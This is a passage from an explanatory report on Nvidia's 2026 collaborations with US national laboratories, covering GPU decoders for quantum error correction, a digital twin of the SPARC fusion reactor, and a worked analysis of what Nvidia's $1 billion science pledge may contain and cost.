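| Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Most likely error |
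|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None |
| Different | Same | Qubit 1 flipped |
| Different | Different | Qubit 2 flipped |
| Same | Different | Qubit 3 flipped |

The program that works out the likely error from the checks is called a decoder. It can be wrong. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the checks give the same result as if only qubit 3 had flipped, and the decoder makes the wrong correction. If each qubit has a 1% chance of flipping, the chance that at least two of them flip is

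3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

so the logical qubit fails about 0.03% of the time instead of 1%.

Real codes are more complicated because qubits are also prone to a second type of error, and because the checks themselves can be wrong and have to be repeated. Bring's code, for example, stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones and has 22 independent checks. One round of checks has about four million possible results, and three rounds have about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. That is too many to list in a table, so the decoder has to calculate the most likely explanation each time. GPUs can speed this up by examining many explanations at once.

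The decoder also has to keep up with the quantum computer. Suppose the computer completes a round of checks every microsecond, but the decoder needs two microseconds per round. After a thousand rounds, the computer reaches an operation that depends on the decoder's output, but the decoder has processed only half of them. The computer waits a millisecond for it to finish, but has to keep checking its qubits in the meantime, which adds another thousand rounds to decode.

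Those take two milliseconds to decode, so a second such operation that follows at once has to wait two milliseconds. The wait doubles with each further operation, to four milliseconds for the third, almost nine minutes for the 20th and more than six days for the 30th. Several decoders working in parallel can prevent the backlog, but each answer still has to arrive quickly, because the qubits may pick up more errors while they wait. A distant data centre would be too slow.

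### NVQLink

NVQLink (a different product from NVLink), which Nvidia announced in October 2025, connects a quantum computer's control electronics to a nearby GPU. The control electronics send the results of the checks over a fast network directly into the GPU's memory. The GPU runs the decoder and sends back its output, which the control electronics use to choose the next operation.

Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has tested this on its 98-qubit computer, Helios. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reported that the company combined Bring's code with a second code and ran the decoder on a Grace Hopper chip. At seven points in the calculation, the next operation depended on a measurement, giving 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible paths. The GPU returned its answer in time at all seven points.

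In a separate test, decoding reduced the logical error rate about 15-fold, from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. The higher rate apparently came from the same operations without the decoder's corrections, so the comparison shows the benefit of error correction, not the advantage of a GPU over an ordinary processor. Quantinuum had already decoded errors in real time on ordinary processors in 2021.

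The experiment was small, and Quantinuum decoded the final results of its most complex test afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026). Helios uses charged atoms as qubits, which work much more slowly than the superconducting circuits in IBM's machines and so give the decoder more time. The test is good evidence that NVQLink works on a real quantum computer, but it provides little evidence about Nvidia's work with the national laboratories because Quantinuum ran it on its own machine.

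### What Fermilab did in September

Fermilab's joint work with Nvidia is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical, open-source software for planning calculations on error-corrected quantum computers. This planning is difficult because the algorithm, the error-correcting code and the hardware affect one another.

The surface code, one of the best-studied codes, shows why. A common approximation for its logical error rate in each round is

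*p*<sub>L</sub> ≈ 0.1 × (*p*/0.01)<sup>(*d*+1)/2</sup>,

where *p* is the physical error rate and *d*, an odd number, is the size of the code. Each logical qubit needs 2*d*² − 1 physical ones. Suppose a calculation needs a logical error rate of 10<sup>−10</sup>. With *p* = 0.001, *d* has to be 17, so each logical qubit takes 577 physical ones. If better hardware reduces *p* to 0.0001, *d* = 9 is enough, and each takes only 161.

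A machine with 1,000 logical qubits would need 577,000 physical qubits in the first case and 161,000 in the second. A different algorithm might need fewer operations and so tolerate a higher error rate, which would change the numbers. Researchers have to compare many combinations before they know what machine to build.

Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer, said a team there had explored these combinations in three weeks, when the work would normally take about five months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work*). That is about seven times faster, but the five months is her estimate, so this is much weaker evidence than a measured comparison between teams with and without the software. The result also concerns planning, since the logical qubits in these studies exist only in simulation.

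Sandia uses the software too, and has built a benchmark called QUOPS to compare the progress of quantum computers. Another user, Iceberg Quantum, estimated with the chip company Diraq that 150,000 physical qubits could provide 1,000 logical ones. Nvidia described this as about a tenth of previous estimates but did not identify them. Much of the improvement could come from a poor baseline, as it did in some early comparisons between GPUs and ordinary processors.

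### What Fermilab plans with IBM and Nvidia

On 16 November 2026, IBM (2026) announced plans with Nvidia and Fermilab for a shared platform that would put Nvidia's DGX B200 servers beside IBM's quantum computers. Some of these computers use IBM's Nighthawk processor, which has 120 qubits and can run programs with up to 7,500 two-qubit operations. According to *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026), the platform is meant to help researchers correct errors while a quantum chip is running. The partners also want to study how several quantum processors could work as one computer.

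The collaboration is still only a plan, in which Fermilab would contribute its expertise in superconducting materials and some demanding physics problems, such as how neutrinos interact with matter. If IBM, Nvidia and Fermilab's scientists adjust the programs and hardware to suit each other, the work would be co-design in the sense used earlier.

Oak Ridge is further along with a competitor of Nvidia. Eleven days before the Fermilab announcement, IBM (2026) launched a platform for quantum error correction with Oak Ridge and AMD. Nvidia is therefore less dominant in quantum research at the laboratories than its 14 second-phase projects might suggest.

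IBM and Nvidia have already finished some related software with Pasqal, another quantum computing company, and open-source developers. It connects quantum processors to Slurm, the program that many supercomputers use to decide which job runs when, so administrators can now reserve time on a quantum processor in much the same way as on a GPU. The software works with different manufacturers' quantum computers, making it a good example of what "architecture-agnostic" could mean in practice.

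### The 13,000-fold decoder

On the same day as the Fermilab platform, NVIDIA announced a separate project, a new decoder that it said was up to 13,000 times faster. *TCBP+JOBS* (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes the decoder and compares it with Tesseract, a very accurate decoder from Google that runs on ordinary processors.

The new decoder first estimates how likely each possible fault is, given the results of the checks. It then uses these estimates to guide many searches on the GPU at once, each looking for a likely combination of faults.

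The 13,000-fold speedup was measured on one family of codes, against one of Tesseract's slower, more thorough settings. In those tests, the new decoder's logical error rate ranged from 3% lower than Tesseract's to 57% higher, so some of the speedup may have come from giving up accuracy. Against Tesseract's faster settings, the speedup ranged from 10-fold to 7,400-fold. On the largest codes, the new decoder made up to 4.5 times fewer errors.

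The group, all Nvidia employees, found that the decoder could return a result within milliseconds, which is fast enough for quantum computers with slow operations, such as Quantinuum's. A superconducting processor like Nighthawk could complete roughly a thousand rounds of checks in a millisecond, so the decoder may be too slow to correct errors in real time on the proposed Fermilab platform. It could still be very useful there for research, because scientists test error-correcting codes by running many simulations, where only the total running time matters.

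In December, NVIDIA announced a further advance in error correction using its Groq 3 LPX system, and presented it as progress towards the Energy Department's quantum targets. The department had launched an effort to develop error-corrected quantum computers on the same day as the October research awards (Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The effort includes a competition to build such a computer that is useful for science by 2028.

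### Simulating a fusion reactor

Nvidia's best-documented fusion project is the digital twin of SPARC, a reactor that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is also taking part in the project. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, at more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature, hydrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy.

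To keep the plasma hot enough, operators need to know how quickly it loses heat. A simulation follows the heat energy *W* in each small volume with an equation like

∂*W*/∂*t* = *P* − *R* − ∇·**q**.

*P* is the heating power, *R* is the energy lost as radiation, and ∇·**q** is the net flow of heat out of the volume. The heat flow **q** is the hard part, because turbulence in the plasma causes most of it.

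A detailed turbulence simulation has to track how many particles are at each position and how fast they are moving. This takes three dimensions for position and two for velocity. Doubling the resolution in all five gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as many points, and the simulation usually needs twice as many time steps, so the work grows 64-fold.

A neural network can replace this calculation. Researchers run the detailed simulation thousands of times under different conditions, then train the network to predict the heat flow from quantities such as the temperature and how steeply it falls towards the edge. The rest of the program still solves the energy equation, but gets **q** from the network.

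For example, suppose a simulation of one experiment needs the heat flow at 50 distances from the centre of the plasma at each of 1,000 moments, which requires 50,000 turbulence calculations. At an hour each, they would take almost six years to run one after another. A network that takes a millisecond per calculation would finish in 50 seconds, so the operators could try out several settings between experiments.

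Such a comparison can overstate how much time the network saves. If researchers had to run 5,000 detailed simulations to train it, those took 5,000 hours before the network could make any predictions. Physicists also have simplified turbulence models that run much faster than the detailed ones, and these would often be the fairer baseline.

Neither Nvidia nor the department has said which calculations AI will replace in the SPARC twin, though heat flow is probably one of them. Nvidia announced new software for simulating fusion conditions in December but has not published speed or accuracy results for the twin, so the funded project is best treated as a plan for now.

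The twin will be hardest to trust in the conditions that matter most, when fusion supplies much of the plasma's heating. In a reactor like SPARC, about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and heats it. This self-heating is one sixth of the total heating when fusion power equals the heating power supplied from outside, and two thirds when fusion power is ten times as large. Few experiments have come close to these conditions, so a network trained on existing data would have to extrapolate, and its errors could be large. The detailed simulations can cover such conditions, but they also need checking against a real plasma.

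SPARC's builders aim by 2028 to get more energy out of the plasma than they put in. Gil hopes the twin will help them do so within weeks or months of switching the reactor on. He contrasted this with Livermore, which achieved energy gain with lasers almost 20 years after its effort began. The comparison is a little unfair to Livermore, because Gil counted SPARC's time only from when it starts running. A better test of the twin would be whether it correctly predicts the results of SPARC's first experiments before the operators run them.

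## What the $1 billion pledge adds

Nvidia announced its $1 billion pledge on the same day as the 12 second-phase awards, but presented its work on those projects separately. The company promised "commitments valued at $1 billion" over five years, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026). Constantin reported that the commitments would support university research, US quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve government needs.

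Nvidia did not name the national laboratories as recipients of the pledge, though it mentioned its two decades of work with them in the announcement.

The company also did not say how it would divide the $1 billion among the three uses. The announcement is consistent with an equal split, but also with $900 million for cloud providers and $50 million for each of the other two uses.

### How the laboratories could still benefit

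The pledge could reach the national laboratories most directly through the Genesis Mission Consortium. Wilkinson reported that the White House counted Nvidia's $1 billion among companies' commitments to the consortium, and all 17 laboratories had joined by July, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). If Nvidia provides its resources through the consortium, laboratory scientists can presumably request some of them. The scientists would have plenty of competition, because the companies' contributions are meant to support more than 15 federal agencies, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026).

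The laboratories could also benefit through universities. Many Genesis Mission teams include both, so a university could use Nvidia's computing to run a calculation that its laboratory partner needs. The University of California runs the Berkeley laboratory, and Nvidia has not said whether work at a university-run laboratory counts as university research.

The laboratories are less certain to benefit through cloud providers. If Nvidia helps a provider build more capacity for government work, a laboratory might be able to rent computing sooner or more cheaply, but it would still have to pay. The provider could also supply computing to the Genesis Mission's research platform, which the White House expects all participating agencies to use.

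In quantum computing, the obvious candidate for the pledge's support is the platform that Fermilab is planning with IBM and Nvidia, but it isn't clear whether Nvidia will donate, lend or sell its servers.

Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, included "national lab infrastructure" among the pledge's aims. Nvidia's own list of uses does not go that far, and Lilly noted that the company had not itemised the $1 billion. It would therefore be unwise to count on new laboratory machines.

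### Is it an investment?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the pledge "a $1 billion investment". The White House counted it as part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. In the Chinese financial press, 杨's *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全* described the pledge as resources worth $1 billion, and the university part as help accessing computing infrastructure.

Huang may have used "investment" loosely, as companies often do, to mean spending on something worthwhile. In the stricter sense, an investor gets an asset in return, such as shares. Nvidia regularly makes this kind of investment in the two industries the pledge is meant to support. In 2025, its venture capital arm bought stakes in the quantum computing companies Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra. In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's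 chips.

If the White House's description is accurate, share purchases like these should not count towards the $1 billion. But the White House used a single phrase for all 11 companies, so it may not describe each pledge exactly. The university part very probably consists of computing, while the form of the other two parts is still unclear.

The form makes a big difference to both sides:

| Form | What the recipient gets | What it costs Nvidia | What Nvidia may get back |
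|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash, which can pay for staff or another company's chips | The full amount, before tax | Goodwill and perhaps early knowledge of the results |
| Computing credit | Time on particular chips, usually with an expiry date | The cost of providing or buying that time | More people who use its chips and software |
| Donated hardware | A machine to keep, and the bills for power, space and staff | The cost of making it, or a lost sale if chips are scarce | More users, and perhaps later orders |
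| Equity investment | Cash, in exchange for part-ownership | The price of the shares, minus whatever they are later worth | A possible profit, some influence and perhaps chip sales |

A grant is usually the most useful kind of support for a research group because it can pay salaries. A climate team whose program doesn't run on GPUs, for example, might need to pay someone for a year to rewrite it. A million dollars in credits would be almost useless to that team until it found the salary elsewhere.

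Nvidia partnered with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of US university research, on a project in which the non-profit institute Ai2 is to build open AI models for scientists. According to Crowdfund Insider's *NSF, NVIDIA Launch $152M Partnership for Open-Source AI Models*, the NSF provided $75 million and Nvidia provided $77 million, including Blackwell servers and software. The public therefore knew each side's share, the recipient and the intended product. Nvidia has not specified any of these for the $1 billion.

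Equity investments can be much larger, because the investor hopes to get the money back. Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion in Intel as part of an agreement to develop products together. In October 2026, AMD committed $1 billion to a share offering by Meta, one of its big customers (Lilly (2026), in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*), which is twice what AMD pledged to the Genesis Mission that month. A national laboratory has no shares to sell, so any part of Nvidia's pledge that goes into equity could reach the laboratories only indirectly.

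### What $100 of credits might cost Nvidia

In the earlier example of credits, a cloud company gave away time on its own chips. Nvidia's case could be more complicated, because it may pay other companies to provide the computing, and those companies buy their chips from Nvidia.

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia gives a university credits that would cost $100 at a cloud company's list price. Nvidia and large customers both pay 40% less than that. The university uses 80% of the credits before they expire, and Nvidia pays only for the hours used. The cloud company spends half of what it receives on more Nvidia chips.

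| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the credits at list price | $100 |
| Price after the 40% discount | $60 |
| What Nvidia pays for the 80% that the university uses | $48 |
| What the cloud company spends on Nvidia chips | $24 |
| Nvidia's gross profit on those chips, at 71% | $17 |
| Net cost to Nvidia | $31 |

The only real figure here is the 71%, which was Nvidia's average gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying for production) in the financial year that ended in January 2026. The last two steps also depend on the cloud company buying chips it would not have bought otherwise. If it already has idle chips, Nvidia earns nothing back and the cost stays at $48.

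If the university would otherwise have paid the list price, it has received $80 worth of computing, for which Nvidia has given up $31.

Donated hardware works similarly. At Nvidia's average margin, a server it sells for $100 costs about $29 to produce, not counting the research that went into the design. But if customers are waiting for chips and Nvidia could have sold the server, giving it away costs the full $100.

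### How much computing is $1 billion?

At $4 an hour, the hypothetical list price used earlier, $1 billion pays for 250 million GPU-hours. That would keep about 5,700 GPUs running continuously for five years, slightly fewer than Perlmutter has.

If Nvidia instead gave away chips worth $40,000 each, $1 billion would provide 25,000 of them, a quarter as many as Argonne expects in Solstice. Renting one GPU for five years at $4 an hour costs about $175,000, more than four times the price of the chip. The difference pays for the rest of the computer, the building, electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit. Universities that received the chips would have to cover most of these costs themselves.

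The same $1 billion could mean 5,700 GPUs or 25,000, and we can't tell which is closer without knowing what form the pledge takes and what prices Nvidia uses. Prices also tend to fall as newer chips appear. If Nvidia fixes the pledge's value in dollars, researchers will get more computing per dollar in later years if it charges prices at the time, but not if it keeps using today's prices.

### Small for Nvidia, large for the laboratories

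The pledge averages $200 million a year. Even if all of it were cash, that would be less than a tenth of one per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year, which was about $216 billion.

Nvidia's pledge averages $200 million a year, which is a lot for public research computing. The Office of Science's computing programme, which pays for the big machines at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge and for research in mathematics and computer science, had a budget of about $1 billion in 2024, about five times as much. That budget excludes weapons computing, which the NNSA pays for separately.

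This comparison makes the pledge look larger than it is, because Nvidia chose the value of its own contribution, whereas Congress provided cash. The pledge is also meant for many universities and companies, while the budget is for one programme. If the laboratories got a tenth of the pledge, they would receive resources worth $20 million a year, or about 2% of that budget.

### The other companies

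Nvidia pledged about 42% of the $2.4 billion. According to IANS, AMD pledged $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. That leaves about $400 million from the other six companies, which include Amazon Web Services and the memory maker Micron.

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to AI models, so their pledges probably consist of free or cheaper use of those models. A dollar of model credits is hard to compare with a dollar of GPU time. A chemist needs GPU time to run her own simulation, but a model may be more useful to her if she wants help reading a thousand papers.

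AMD's $500 million pledge is half the size of Nvidia's but larger relative to revenue. It equals about 1.4% of AMD's 2025 revenue of about $35 billion, while Nvidia's whole pledge equals 0.5% of a year's revenue. But we don't have AMD's terms, including the number of years, and its chips presumably also cost much less to make than to buy.

It may matter more to the laboratories that both companies are giving, because a team that receives credits from each can test its program on both kinds of chip before deciding which to rely on.

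### Did the White House count some of the money twice?

In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in support from members of the consortium, including computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. The department did not list the amounts by company, and the White House did not say whether its October figure of $2.4 billion included any of the $800 million.

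If the July and October totals are completely separate, companies and other partners have promised more than $3.2 billion. If the October total includes everything promised in July, they have promised $2.4 billion, of which at most $1.6 billion was new in October.

The July and October totals are unlikely to overlap completely. The consortium had 41 industrial, non-profit and philanthropic members in July, while the October total covers only 11 companies. Microsoft announced its $60 million on the same day as the July total but is not among the seven companies IANS named in October. Partial overlap is quite possible, since a company that promised credits in July could have included them in a larger pledge in October.

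Commitments within the October package could also overlap. The package included a $1 billion plan by universities, industry and the state of Georgia for scientific computing and training, with more than 14 universities in 10 states taking part in a regional consortium. If Nvidia supplied equipment for this plan under its own pledge, the same servers could be counted in both figures. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a list of what each company is giving.

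### Nvidia's other pledges

Nvidia has made similar but smaller promises before. It contributed $30 million to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched in 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and AI models. Sumability's *U.S. Launches National AI Research Resource to Advance Innovation* describes the contribution as technology provided over two years, including Nvidia's cloud service and business software.

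A week after the US pledge, Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing capacity, instead of grants, for work on AI safety. British cloud companies will provide the capacity, EconoTimes reported in *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

| Pledge | Value | Length | Average per year | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | $30 million | 2 years | $15 million | Cloud computing and software |
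| UK AI safety research, 2026 | $250 million | 5 years | $50 million | Computing through British cloud companies |
| US science, 2026 | $1 billion | 5 years | $200 million | Not itemised |

The US pledge is by far the largest, at about 13 times the yearly value of the NAIRR contribution. The British pledge is slightly larger per person, and its terms are clearer. Nvidia has said what the researchers will get and named groups led by Oxford University and University College London. It separately announced plans to invest in five British start-ups, including Riverlane, which works on quantum error correction. The $1 billion US pledge covers support for both quantum computing and universities, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, is investment rather than gifts.

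Even in Britain, Nvidia had not settled on its cloud partners or the terms of their arrangements when it made the announcement. The company apparently tends to announce a value before working out how to deliver it.

The national laboratories also took part in the NAIRR pilot, but as donors of computing time, which the Energy Department contributed on Summit at Oak Ridge and on AI test systems at Argonne. A programme that Nvidia supports can therefore include the laboratories without giving them more computing.

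### Does the pledge extend the laboratory history?

The pledge would continue Nvidia's history with the laboratories only if it helped the same recipients, kept the same kind of relationship, and gave the laboratories resources they would not otherwise have had.

The pledge's recipients only partly overlap with those of Nvidia's earlier work. Since 2005, Nvidia's documented dealings with the laboratories have centred on machines at particular sites, such as Sandia's graphics clusters, Titan and Summit. The pledge names universities, quantum computing and cloud providers. The laboratories could benefit through the consortium described above, but Nvidia could deliver the full $1 billion without giving any of it to a laboratory.

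Nvidia is also now to provide resources to the government, which paid it under the earlier sales and research contracts, either directly or through a computer manufacturer. The closest precedent is PathForward, which required the six companies to put in at least $172 million of their own, and Nvidia's pledge is almost six times that amount. But the PathForward companies spent the money on their own products, under contracts with 267 milestones that the laboratories could check. No such contract is public for the pledge, and a laboratory that receives free computing has little power to demand a better chip.

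If "partnership" means a general habit of working together, the pledge can reasonably be seen as a natural next step, with Nvidia giving something back after twenty years of orders. It is not co-design or shared funding in the sense used here, because neither side has publicly agreed to develop anything jointly under it.

The hardest part to judge is whether the resources are new. If the pledge consists of computing for researchers, most of it should be. Nvidia's NAIRR contribution and its share of the NSF partnership total $107 million, so even if the pledge replaced programmes of that size, close to $900 million would be left. But if Nvidia counts commercial investments in quantum and cloud companies, it might have made many of them without the pledge. Its purchase of CoreWeave shares alone was worth twice the amount pledged.

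On the public evidence, the pledge is better described as a new programme for US science that the laboratories may be able to use than as part of their history with Nvidia. That could change if Nvidia signs agreements with particular laboratories.

### Objections to this kind of giving

The pledge could be a cheap way for Nvidia to build its market. Students who learn to program with free access to Nvidia's chips are likely to ask for the same chips in their first jobs. IBM did something similar in the 1950s, when it gave universities up to 60% off its 650 computer if they taught computing courses, and a generation of programmers learned on IBM machines.

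Donated GPU time is still useful to a biologist looking for a promising drug, even if Nvidia has a commercial motive for donating it. Most AI researchers already use Nvidia's chips, so the pledge probably creates fewer new customers than IBM's discounts did. It may do more to keep existing customers from moving to AMD, which has a similar reason for offering its own $500 million. Nvidia's motive is a good reason not to treat the full amount as charity, but it doesn't give a university much reason to refuse the help.

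Dependence on free computing is a more serious problem. If a laboratory or university designs a project around it, it has to find other money when the credits run out. Public funding may not cover the cost. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science official expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. Politicians could also cite companies' gifts to justify cuts, although computing credits can't pay salaries.

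The pledge is small enough to limit this danger. The federal government spends about $60 billion a year on university research, some 300 times the pledge's average of $200 million a year, so Nvidia could not replace federal funding. The pledge's five years are also longer than many research grants last. The risk is greater in computing alone, where $200 million is a substantial sum. A research group can reduce this risk by writing portable programs, for example with Kokkos, and by keeping enough of its own budget to finish a project on another machine. This is easier for a large laboratory with its own supercomputers than for a small university department.

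Nobody outside Nvidia can check the value, which remains an objection. The company has not said whether it uses list prices, discounted prices or its own costs. In the example above, these ranged from $100 to $31 for the same credits. Nvidia could in principle meet a $1 billion target with less computing by charging higher prices.

The White House included Nvidia's $1 billion in the total for a national programme, and the public can't judge that total without knowing what the $1 billion contains. Nvidia might reply that list prices are the normal way to value credits, that its agreements with cloud companies are confidential, and that recipients will know what they have received. The government is also not paying, so there are no public funds to audit. These are fair points about a private gift, but they don't give the public a way to judge the programme's total.

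Nvidia could largely answer the objection without revealing its costs by publishing the number of GPU-hours it provides each year, the type of chip and the recipients. A university can confirm that it received a million GPU-hours on Blackwell chips, and others can work out what those hours were worth.

### Delivery by December 2026

By early December, there was no report that Nvidia had delivered any of the $1 billion, named a recipient or published further terms. This is not surprising after two months. If Nvidia delivered the money evenly from the day it announced the pledge, it would have provided only about $32 million by then.

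Nvidia has announced work in the fields that the pledge covers, including the fusion and quantum projects described earlier. On 1 December, it added a collaboration with the government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health on autonomous medical robots. It isn't clear whether Nvidia counts any of this work, or the servers for the Fermilab platform, towards the $1 billion.
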